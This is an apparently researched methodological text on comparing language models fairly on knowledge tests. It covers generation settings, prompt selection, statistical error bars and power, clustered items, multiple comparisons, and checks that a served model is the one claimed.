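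A tester can measure how much reading an image lowers a model's score by giving it items that need no picture, once as typed text and once as screenshots. If the screenshots lower one model's score more than the other's, typed text is the fairer format for comparing their knowledge. Items with essential diagrams have no neutral text version, as West's compass directions for the ball on a string showed, so it is better to report their scores separately.

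### Why equal settings may not be equal

Using the same setting for every model creates identical conditions only if the setting affects every model in the same way. Temperature doesn't, because it acts on each model's own probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that starts at 60% and 40% between two options still varies a good deal between runs. A model that starts at 90% and 10% ends up at about 99% and 1%, so it hardly varies.

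Sampling temperature affects the consistency of answers more than the average score. When Ariel and colleagues reran five models at a temperature of 0.7 instead of always taking the most likely token, the measured gains from reasoning changed by less than a point.

Reasoning levels have no common scale. OpenAI lists seven values, from "none" to "max", and the ones available depend on the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five, from "low" to "max". The default is "high" on most Claude models but "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, so even two Claude models left at their defaults may run at different levels.

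A level does not fix the amount of reasoning either. Whether Claude reasons varies by request, and no level guarantees that it will. The wording of the prompt also affects this. Anthropic suggests "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage reasoning, but warns that this is unreliable on Haiku 5.5. Adding such a phrase to every prompt would change how much one model reasons and perhaps leave another unaffected.

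Some settings cannot be combined. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the company's reasoning models generally do not accept a temperature setting, although GPT-5.2 does when reasoning is off, as it is by default. *Extended thinking*, a page in Amazon's AWS documentation, states that Claude's reasoning cannot be used with a changed temperature or with a reply that the tester has started, which also rules out the cut-off answers that Ariel and colleagues used. According to another AWS page, *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests to turn reasoning off, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepts them.

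A tester cannot run GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 at a temperature of 0.7 with the same reasoning setting, because GPT-5.2 allows that temperature only with reasoning off, and Fable 5.1's reasoning cannot be turned off. It is better to let the temperatures differ than the reasoning settings, because reasoning has changed scores much more than temperature has.

A setting can also have no effect without the tester noticing. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting without returning an error. A later OpenRouter notice reports that until 22 June 2026 the service also ignored one of its own settings for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models, so anyone who used that setting to compare "low" with "high" on those models before then was testing the same configuration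 twice.

A limit on reply length can also cut off some models before they reach an answer. Anthropic counts reasoning toward the limit, so a limit that is ample for a model that answers briefly can be too low for one that reasons at length. The limit should be high enough that no model hits it.

Testers can check most of this with a few trial requests. Anthropic reports how many tokens a model spent on reasoning, so testers can see whether a higher level uses more. The most informative comparison is to run each model at two or more levels and report the reasoning tokens beside each score. If model A leads at every level, the choice of level does not affect the conclusion. If A leads only when it uses five times as many tokens, the reader should know that.

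### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every model takes every item under every combination of conditions. Suppose a tester has three models, X, Y and Z, and 100 four-option items. There are four prompts:

1. Give only the letter.
2. Reason briefly, then give the letter.
3. The same request as prompt 2 in different words.
4. Prompt 2 with three worked examples.

Each item also appears four times under each prompt, with the options rotated so that the correct answer is in each position, A to D, once. That makes 1,600 replies per model and 4,800 in all. The table gives invented percentages of correct answers. Each prompt's score is an average over the four positions, and each position's score is an average over the four prompts.

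| Condition | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, letter only | 78 | 70 | 64 |
| Prompt 2, reasoning | 82 | 72 | 74 |
| Prompt 3, reasoning reworded | 81 | 73 | 72 |
| Prompt 4, worked examples | 83 | 69 | 74 |
| Key at A | 81 | 71 | 66 |
| Key at B | 80 | 72 | 69 |
| Key at C | 82 | 70 | 72 |
| Key at D | 81 | 71 | 77 |
| Average | 81 | 71 | 71 |

X leads in every row, so its first place does not depend on the tester's choices, but the order of Y and Z does. Y leads Z by six points when every model gets prompt 1, while Z leads by 74 to 73 when each model gets its best prompt. A tester who gave Y prompt 3 and Z prompt 1 would report a nine-point lead for Y, although the two models have the same average.

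In the lower rows, Z's score rises by 11 points as the key moves from A to D, a difference lost in the average. Z therefore tends to choose late options when unsure, and it would beat Y on a test with most keys at D.

Averages over prompts depend on which prompts the tester included. Without prompt 1, Y would average 71.3 and Z 73.3. Leaving out prompt 1 is reasonable if the test is meant to measure what a model knows when it can work through a question, but the tester has to decide that before seeing the scores. Looking at all 16 combinations of prompt and position also helps, because the averages can hide a reversal.

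The design can also include the reasoning setting. Two levels would double the number of replies to 9,600. A tester who cannot collect that many can run the full design on a random quarter of the items and use one prompt and one reasoning level for the rest. A quarter is enough to find a strong dependence on the prompt, such as Z's, but the tester may miss a small one.

### Choosing prompts without using the test items

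Picking each model's best score from such a table would overstate the model's true level, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. If five prompts are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five will average about 2.3 points above the true level. With ten prompts, the excess is about 3.1 points. A developer that tries ten prompts on its own model and two on a rival's therefore gains an advantage of about two points from luck alone.

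Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends refining prompts on one set of material and confirming the final prompt on another, and lists reporting only the best case as a common mistake. Aali and colleagues followed the first part of this advice. For GPQA, their software searched 358 questions for worked examples, compared candidate prompts on 90 others, and did not use the 446 test questions. But they took the highest of the five test scores as each model's best, so their six-point gain is probably a little too high. The gain from simply asking a model to reason does not have this problem, because it comes from a single prompt.

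For a comparison of two models on a concept inventory, the procedure could be:

1. Collect practice items in the same field and format. A 30-item inventory is too short to split, so they can come from another inventory on a neighboring topic or from newly written items.
2. Write the candidate prompts before seeing any results, and try all of them on every model, so that each model has the same number of chances.
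3. From the practice scores, choose the prompt with the best average over all the models and, separately, the best prompt for each model.
4. Fix these prompts, the reasoning levels and the rule for reading answers, then run the test with both choices.

The practice items should be about as hard as the test, because every prompt may look equally good on easy ones. A few dozen items can show that a prompt prevents a model from reasoning or produces unreadable replies, but they cannot separate two prompts that differ by one or two points. When the practice scores are that close, the simpler prompt is the better choice, and it can serve for every model.

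## How large a difference between two models must be to count

Even after a tester has fixed the prompts, settings and scoring rule, two equally knowledgeable models will seldom get exactly the same score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the starting point for working out how much of a gap is due to chance. It applies the statistics of experiments to language model tests, treating the items of a test as a random draw from a large, unseen population of similar items. A model's score then depends on chance both in which items the makers included and in how the model happened to answer each one.

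### Items and runs

For a test of n items with K runs each, the two parts add up:

variance of the score = (B + W / K) / n

B is the variance between items, a measure of how much the model's long-run probability p of answering correctly differs from item to item. W is the variance within items, the average of p(1 − p) over all items. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on the entire population of items.

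The relativity inventory is a good example because Tufino and colleagues published results for every item. GPT-5.2 with reasoning off averaged 73.3% over 21 items and 30 runs, and its success rates on the items had a standard deviation of 37.2 points. The choice of items therefore contributes a standard error of about 37.2 / √21, or 8 points. If p is the success rate on an item, the average of p(1 − p) over the 21 items is 0.064, so variation between runs contributes √(0.064 / 630), or 1 point. The 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time, runs from about 56% to 90%.

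The table shows the standard error for other designs, assuming that any new items would vary as much as the existing ones.

| Items | Runs per item | Replies | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 21 | 9.8 |
| 21 | 30 | 630 | 8.1 |
| 21 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 8.1 |
| 84 | 1 | 84 | 4.9 |
| 630 | 1 | 630 | 1.8 |

Increasing the number of runs from 30 to 1,000 barely reduces the standard error, because K divides only W. A common mistake is to treat the 630 replies as independent. This gives a standard error of 1.8 points, which would be right for 630 different items but is far too small for 21 items asked 30 times each.

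### When items count as a sample

The item part matters only if the claim goes beyond the items in the test. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the item part. NIST tested 22 leading models and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

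Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving theory test with public questions and a set of important open problems as cases where only the fixed set of questions matters. A claim about which model knows more physics extends beyond the questions asked, so its uncertainty must include variation from the choice of questions.

However, the makers of a concept inventory do not draw items at random. The random-sampling formula can overstate the error, because a second inventory built to the same plan would cover the same ideas. The formula also leaves out any error from topics the plan omits. The 8 points are best understood as a rough estimate of how much the score would change if the same makers wrote 21 new items in the same way.

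### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models usually answer the same items, and some items are hard for both. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the models' scores on each item, then the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation caused by shared item difficulty, so the comparison is more precise when the models tend to get the same items wrong.

Suppose models A and B each answer 30 items once. A gets 26 right and B gets 22, a lead of 13 percentage points. Both are right on 20 items and both are wrong on two. A alone is right on six, and B alone on two. McNemar's exact test uses only these eight disagreements, because the other 22 items don't help to decide which model is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two, in either direction, would be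 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256, or 0.29. This probability is the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so A's lead would not count as significant.

The 95% interval for the gap is also inconclusive, because it includes zero. The differences are +1 on six items, −1 on two and 0 on the other 22, with a standard deviation of 0.51. The standard error is 0.51 / √30, or 9.3 points, so the interval runs from about −5 to 31 points. With ten times as many items in the same proportions, only A would be right on 60 items and only B on 20. The gap would still be 13 points, but the interval would run from about 8 to 19 points and the p-value would be below 0.0001.

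With eight disagreements, a split of seven to one gives a p-value of 0.07, so only a split of eight to none is significant. With five or fewer, no split is significant. A tester can therefore tell from the number of disagreements alone that some comparisons cannot be settled.

When scores are averaged over runs, the uncertainty in a gap depends on whether the comparison covers only the items tested or similar items too. On the relativity inventory, Gemini 3 Flash led Gemini 3 Pro by 8.4 points. The two models scored equally on 16 of the 21 items, and Flash led on the other five by 3 to 80 points. For these 21 items alone, the standard error of the gap comes only from the runs and is about 1 point, so Flash's lead is clear. For similar items, the standard error is 4.5 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 18, so Flash is probably ahead, but the test does not establish it.

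### How many runs are worth having

Wang measured two sources of random variation in the score difference between models: the choice of test items and the randomness in the models' answers from run to run. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, with both models in a pair tested on the same items, the variation between runs was typically larger. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the variation from the choice of items was usually less than half the variation between runs. Similar models tend to do badly on the same items, so pairing them cancels much of the variation from item choice, but the randomness in their answers is independent and does not cancel.

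This is consistent with the first table, where the item part was eight times the run part, because that table covered a single model that had already made 30 runs. The gap between Flash and Pro fits Wang's finding. With one run per item, the run part of the gap's standard error would be about 5.3 points and the item part 4.4. The total standard error would be 6.9 points with one run, 5.0 with five and 4.5 with 30, and more runs could not bring it below 4.4. The first few runs therefore reduce the error substantially, but after about ten it is better to spend the money on more items.

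Miller's formulas lead to similar advice. If a model's chances of answering the items correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running the test twice instead of once reduces the variance of its score by a third, and running it four times halves the variance. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester does not pair their results by problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

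*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reduces the number of runs needed by using a statistical model that pools information across tasks. It reports that estimates from five runs per task stayed close to those from 80.

Some testers set the temperature to zero instead, so that the model gives the same answer each time. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. If a model's chance of success on true-or-false items is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at temperature zero it always gets the items above one half right and those below it wrong. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce it. The average score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it rises from 67% to 75%. Wang saw the same shift in variance in a code-reasoning test, where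 the variance between items was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and the variance between runs was larger at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Atil and colleagues found in 2025 that outputs vary between runs even under settings meant to prevent it, and that this can change the ranking of models, as *MARO* (2026) recounts. Takayama and Shimizu cite a case in which GPT-4 Turbo reported different probabilities for identical requests at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. A single run at temperature zero is therefore still subject to run-to-run variation, and the tester cannot tell how much from that run alone.

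Scores can vary widely between runs when models reason at length. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each configuration 30 times and found ten combinations of model and benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.04 or more. If scores range from 0 to 1, two runs of one of these combinations would typically differ by more than 4 percentage points.

### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. If two models take every item once, disagree on a share d of them, and truly differ by a gap g, the number of items needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is

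n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

In the simplest case, Miller's sample-size formula gives 7.85 × 0.2475 / 0.0025, or about 780 items, for a 5-point gap between models that disagree on a quarter of the items. A quarter is a reasonable guess for the disagreement rate. Wang's rule of thumb is that the variance of the difference is about p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.19 at 75%.

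| Share of items on which the models disagree | To detect a gap of 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,900 | 460 | 110 |
| 25% | 4,900 | 780 | 190 |
| 40% | 7,800 | 1,250 | 310 |

Averaging over runs reduces these numbers because some of the disagreements are due to chance. In one of Miller's examples, increasing the number of runs from one to ten on a 198-item test lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

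If two models disagree on a quarter of the items, a 30-item test has 80% power to detect a gap only if the gap is at least about 23 points, which requires nearly every disagreement to favor the same model. If the true gap is 5 points, the test will put the weaker model ahead about 23% of the time and produce a tie about 13% of the time.

A small test also exaggerates the gaps it detects. With one run on 30 items, a lead must be at least six items, or 20 points, to be significant under McNemar's exact test. If the true gap is 5 points, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it at least fourfold.

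### Items that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that the items are independent. But many tests contain sets of items about one passage, diagram or situation, and a model that misreads it may get the whole set wrong. For example, the relativity inventory has two items about liquid on a slope, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning off nearly always got both wrong.

The design effect measures how much this matters. For groups of m items,

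design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same group. If a 30-item test consists of ten groups of three and ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 1.8, and the test is only as precise as one with 30 / 1.8, or about 17, separate items.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary between sets of grade-school math problems that software generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. When each set had 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points. When each set had ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

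Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. To compute it, the tester takes every pair of items in the same group, multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score, and adds these products to the variance. On a math test with 250 questions, each translated into several languages, this raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. To compare two models, the tester does the same with the differences between their scores on each item.

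The clustered standard error needs a reasonable number of groups to be reliable. Qiu found that resampling whole templates, a closely related method, produced intervals that covered the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. Estimating ρ from other results and widening the ordinary interval to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. For a software engineering benchmark, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two code repositories.

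Groups of related questions do not make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow if every version of the test would contain the groups in the same proportions. Qiu grouped 500 mathematics problems by subject and level. Ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix of groups varied between draws, and 99% of the time when it was fixed. Topics in a planned inventory are fixed in the same way, but a diagram shared by several questions adds chance variation if the makers could have used a different one.

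Option orders, prompt versions and translations of one item also form a group. A design with 100 items and 16 combinations of prompt and option order yields 1,600 replies but still has only 100 independent items.

### Error bars on small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept such intervals for tests with thousands of items but object to them for small tests. They simulated 80,000 test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, each generated from a known true accuracy, and counted how often the intervals contained that accuracy. Even at 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly redrawing the test's items with replacement, also contained it too rarely.

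The failure is most obvious at the top of the scale. For a model that gets 30 out of 30, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single score:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of correct answers and z is 1.96. For 30 out of 30, the interval runs from 89% to 100%. For model A's 26 out of 30, it runs from 70% to 95%, whereas the usual formula gives 75% to 99%.

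They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by assuming that every level of accuracy is equally likely and then update that assumption with the results. These intervals worked well at every sample size and can be extended to paired models and grouped items, where the simpler methods did badly on small samples. The interval of −5 to 31 points for the difference between A and B is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

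A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better than the other. In the 30-item example, A won six disagreements and lost two. If every value of A's chance of winning a disagreement is treated as equally likely before the test, this result gives a 91% probability that A is more likely than B to win a disagreement. This is consistent with the p-value of 0.29, which is the chance that equal models would produce a split at least this lopsided in either direction. The 91% depends on the starting assumption, and a tester who expected the models to be nearly equal would get a lower figure.

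The disagreement between Miller and Bowyer and colleagues is mostly about test size. Miller advises makers of new tests to write at least 1,000 items, and at that size the methods give nearly the same answer. For a concept inventory with 20 to 30 items, Bowyer and colleagues' objection is sound and easy to act on, because standard software includes the Wilson interval. For evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offers HiBayES, software that analyzes related tasks together so that each estimate can draw on the others.

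### Several models at once

Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally good, a tester who compared every pair at the 5% level would still expect about five significant differences.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Suppose comparing three models in pairs gives p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04. Each must be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, so only the first counts. This limits the chance of making any false claim to 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. With six models, and so 15 comparisons, detecting the 5-point gap would take about 1,400 items instead of 780.

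The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false claims among the claims made. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05. The tester finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that difference, and every difference with a smaller p-value, as significant. Here that means all three. This looser correction suits a survey whose findings others will check, while the stricter one suits a claim that one particular model is the best.

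Either method works only if the tester counts every comparison. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which used McNemar's exact test, also reported a correction over all 290 tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method to its main tests and labeled the others exploratory. Comparisons by topic, prompt or reasoning level also belong in the count, unless the tester named a single main comparison before seeing the scores.

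A ranking with one error bar per model cannot replace the pairwise tests. Suppose two models differ by 12 items out of 300, or 4 points. If they are closely related and disagree on only 14 items, the better model is right on 13 of them and the p-value is 0.002. If they are unrelated and disagree on 60, the better model is right on 36 and the p-value is about 0.16. Both pairs could have the same scores and error bars, so Wang recommends that leaderboard makers publish comparisons for all pairs.

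### Why Cronbach's alpha does not help

Cronbach's alpha, which people who test students would use to judge the consistency of scores, depends on who takes the test. With only a handful of models, its value is close to arbitrary.

On the relativity inventory, alpha depends heavily on which models are compared. With each model's success rate on an item as its score, alpha is 0.88 for Flash, Pro and GPT-5.2 without reasoning, higher than the 0.78 for the 267 students. On the same 21 items, it is −0.12 for Pro and GPT-5.2 at medium and high reasoning. Total scores are far apart in the first group, but in the second they lie within four points of one another, so differences on single items outweigh the differences in total score.

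Adding similar models to the group helps little. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*) estimated how much models agree beyond what their ability and the items' difficulty would explain. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, because the calculation treated the models' shared successes and failures as signs that items were very easy or very hard. The excess reappeared as they added models from other companies. Such statistics depend as much on the chosen models as on the test.

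A tester can check whether a ranking is stable by resampling the items, a method called the bootstrap. For models A and B, this means drawing 30 items with replacement from the test's 30, many times over, and counting how often each model leads. A leads in about 90% of the draws, B in about 5%, and they tie in the rest. Bowyer and colleagues' results for the bootstrap suggest that 90% is somewhat too high for a test this short.

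## Which model was tested: names, versions and records

Every calculation in a comparison assumes that the same two models answered throughout. But a tester usually knows only the name a company sells a model under. The system behind that name can change between runs, and two people who use it on the same day can get different systems.

### What a name can stand for

A dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 should stay fixed. A name without a date is often an alias that the company can move to a newer version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026 to improve the style and quality of its responses, without changing its name.

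One name can also cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router, which is software that picks one of them for each request. The router based its choice partly on the request's complexity, and OpenAI kept retraining it on users' behavior. Smaller "mini" models took over when a user reached a usage limit. If a tester had pasted 30 items into a chat one at a time, the fast model might have answered the easy ones, the reasoning model the hard ones, and a mini model the last few.

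Which model a user gets also depends on the subscription and the interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that free users would get the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by default. According to the technology news site 9to5Mac, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and then released a version under the same name for everyday ChatGPT conversations. The company expected that version to make fewer factual mistakes, so it might well score differently on a knowledge test.

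Web apps usually add a system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the user, before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt for users on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

An API is the better choice for comparing models because the tester can request a snapshot and write the system prompt. However, *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots' replies, points out that outsiders cannot check whether a company routes or processes API requests before or after the model handles them.

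### One open model, many hosts

The name of an open-weight model may not fully identify what was tested, because although anyone can download the model's files, most people use it through a hosting company. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 providers in late 2025 and found 23 that offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Hosts differed in speed, in how much text they let the model take in, and in how they handled errors. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show how much a test score would vary from host to host.

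Precision is the difference most likely to affect answers. A model consists of billions of numbers, and a host can halve the memory they need by storing each one in 8 bits instead of 16. This rounding, called quantization, can change which token is most probable. *compar:IA* aims to use full-precision or high-quality versions but warns that some hosts may serve 8-bit or coarser ones without saying so. At first, the site also ran open models without a system prompt, while closed models usually had one, which may have disadvantaged the open models.

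### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

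In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was checking for divisors, so the collapse in accuracy came from a change in the default guess.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and on the enlarged set accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. They drew these numbers from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and so easy to recognize, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to prevent that shortcut.

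Part of the remaining fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

Scoring explains another apparent decline. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as written fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the study shows a change in behavior but no loss of ability.

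The medical exam is closer to a knowledge test. GPT-4's score fell 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% of the answers could therefore have gone from right to wrong, with 4.0% going from wrong to right. Some of the changes may be chance variation between runs. On an opinion survey, two runs of the same GPT-3.5 snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of questions for one snapshot and 7.0% for the other, compared with 27% between the snapshots.

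The study shows what could happen to someone who asked for "GPT-4" in March and again in June. It does not show that a fixed snapshot changed without notice, because both versions carried dates.

### Changes without notice

To test directly for unannounced changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer particular models. They recorded the log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Because these vary slightly between identical requests, they compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only shifts that were large both in absolute terms and for that endpoint.

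They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o that Kortemeyer and colleagues had tested. A GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure service showed one change, although it may have served a different snapshot.

No company confirmed a specific change, but one host, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a single step of extra training, so a change it flags may not affect a test score. One of the 37 flagged changes was probably only a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text. The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned.

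### Testing whether two services run the same model

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check a model's identity using only its written replies. Five prompts ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The tester collects 1,000 answers per prompt from a trusted service and 50 from the service being checked, then compares the two patterns with a chi-squared test.

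Suppose the trusted service picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, 3 in 300, and another number in 100. The other service's counts are 20, 20 and 10 out of 50 answers. If the two services had the same preferences, the expected counts for the other service would be about 29.5, 15.2 and 5.2. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all six counts, which gives 9.3 and a p-value of 0.009.

The five p-values then go into the Cauchy combination test:

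T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p)) over the prompts

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

If the other four p-values are all 0.5, they contribute nothing, and the combined p-value is 0.047. A clear difference on one prompt out of five can therefore be enough to reject the claim that the services behave alike.

For four models that Miao and colleagues studied in detail, this test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per check. But minor changes to the settings, such as a neutral system prompt, led it to flag Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of checks, although the model was the same. A rejection therefore means that two services behave differently, not necessarily that one has swapped the model. Either matters to a tester, since a hidden prompt can change scores too.

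*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and tested three of them. The test compared replies to set questions with a database of known models. At 11 of 24 endpoints, the best match was a model other than the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so false alarms would explain fewer than one of the 11. Even when an endpoint passes an identity check, the right score is not guaranteed.

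The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be genuine at all three resellers, but its accuracy on MedQA was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. By contrast, one reseller's "GPT-4o mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o mini scores 44.6% on GPQA and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%, so a tester would have had no reason to suspect a substitution from the GPQA score.

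### Matching dates and repeating anchor items

Comparing a new version of one model with an old version of another mixes the difference between the models with the effects of months of development. The table shows how much this can matter. It gives GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on Chen and colleagues' prime number test, in percentage points, for each pairing of snapshots.

| | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
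|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 34.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4, June | 1.5 | −25.1 |

Even the two same-month comparisons disagree, so each result applies only to the pair of versions tested. But a same-month comparison can still help someone choosing a model. If one company has just released a model and the other is about to, the tester should give both release dates and test both companies' models again after the second release.

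A short testing window also reduces the chance that a model changes partway through. Chauvin and colleagues observed 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance that at least one of two models changed would be about 9% during a three-week study and 58% over six months. The rate comes mostly from hosted open models, and it would be lower for dated snapshots from a company like OpenAI. Alternating requests between the models ensures that both are tested over the same dates.

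Anchor items are a fixed set of questions that the tester repeats, for example on the first and last day of a study and again in any later study. Chauvin and colleagues used 100 algebra questions from MMLU, each answered ten times, and compared the accuracy on each question before and after a change. When they compared a randomly chosen altered model with an unaltered one, the anchor test gave the altered model the higher change score 88% of the time, against 92% for the log probability method. The anchor test needs no special access, but running it every hour for a year would cost $332, against 14 cents for the log probability method. Running it only at the start and end of a study costs very little.

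The tester should compare anchors item by item, because if six answers go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the total moves by only one. To tell a real change from chance, the tester also needs two sets of anchor runs from the same day, which show how much the answers vary when the model has not changed.

### What nobody can repeat after a withdrawal

Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it. Other researchers can no longer collect more runs, try a different prompt or reasoning level, add new items, find out why the model failed an item, or compare it with a later model on a new test. Tufino and colleagues lost access to one of their Gemini models this way, and they accept that studies like theirs are tied to a date and that exact replication is sometimes impossible.

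A successor is a different model, even if the company switches users to it automatically. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models. Anyone who reopened a GPT-5.1 chat to repeat a test would have tested a newer model.

If a model's replies are saved, others can check part of the study by extracting the answers again, correcting a faulty answer key, recoding the explanations, or applying a new statistical method. If only the total scores are saved, readers must take them on trust. Open-weight models are the exception, because a tester who has kept the files can run them again, although different software or hardware may change some answers.

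### What to record

Reporting checklists such as MI-CLEAR-LLM and CHART list what researchers should disclose about a study that used a language model. Lin points out that these checklists do not specify what evidence a claim needs. A fully documented comparison can still use a test that does not measure the intended knowledge. Lin's workflow includes a list of records, which the table below extends to knowledge tests.

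| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Company, host, interface and subscription | The same name can lead to different models or settings |
| Exact model identifier, both as requested and as returned by the service | An alias may point to a new snapshot |
| Release date and training cutoff, if known | Readers can see whether one model is much older, and whether the test was public before training ended |
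| Date and time of every request | Others can match odd results to a known update |
| System prompt and user prompt, word for word | Small changes in wording can alter scores |
| Reasoning level, temperature, reply limit, and access to search or other tools | Defaults differ between models and change over time |
| For open models, the precision, serving software and a copy of the files | Hosts may run the same model differently |
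| Item version, option order and run number for each reply | Paired comparisons need replies to the same items |
| Every raw reply, including blanks and errors | Nobody can collect them again after a withdrawal |
| Answer key, extraction rule and scoring code | Others can find and correct scoring mistakes |
| Anchor results from the start and end | They can reveal a change during the study |
| Every departure from the plan | Readers can judge whether a change made after seeing the scores favored one model |
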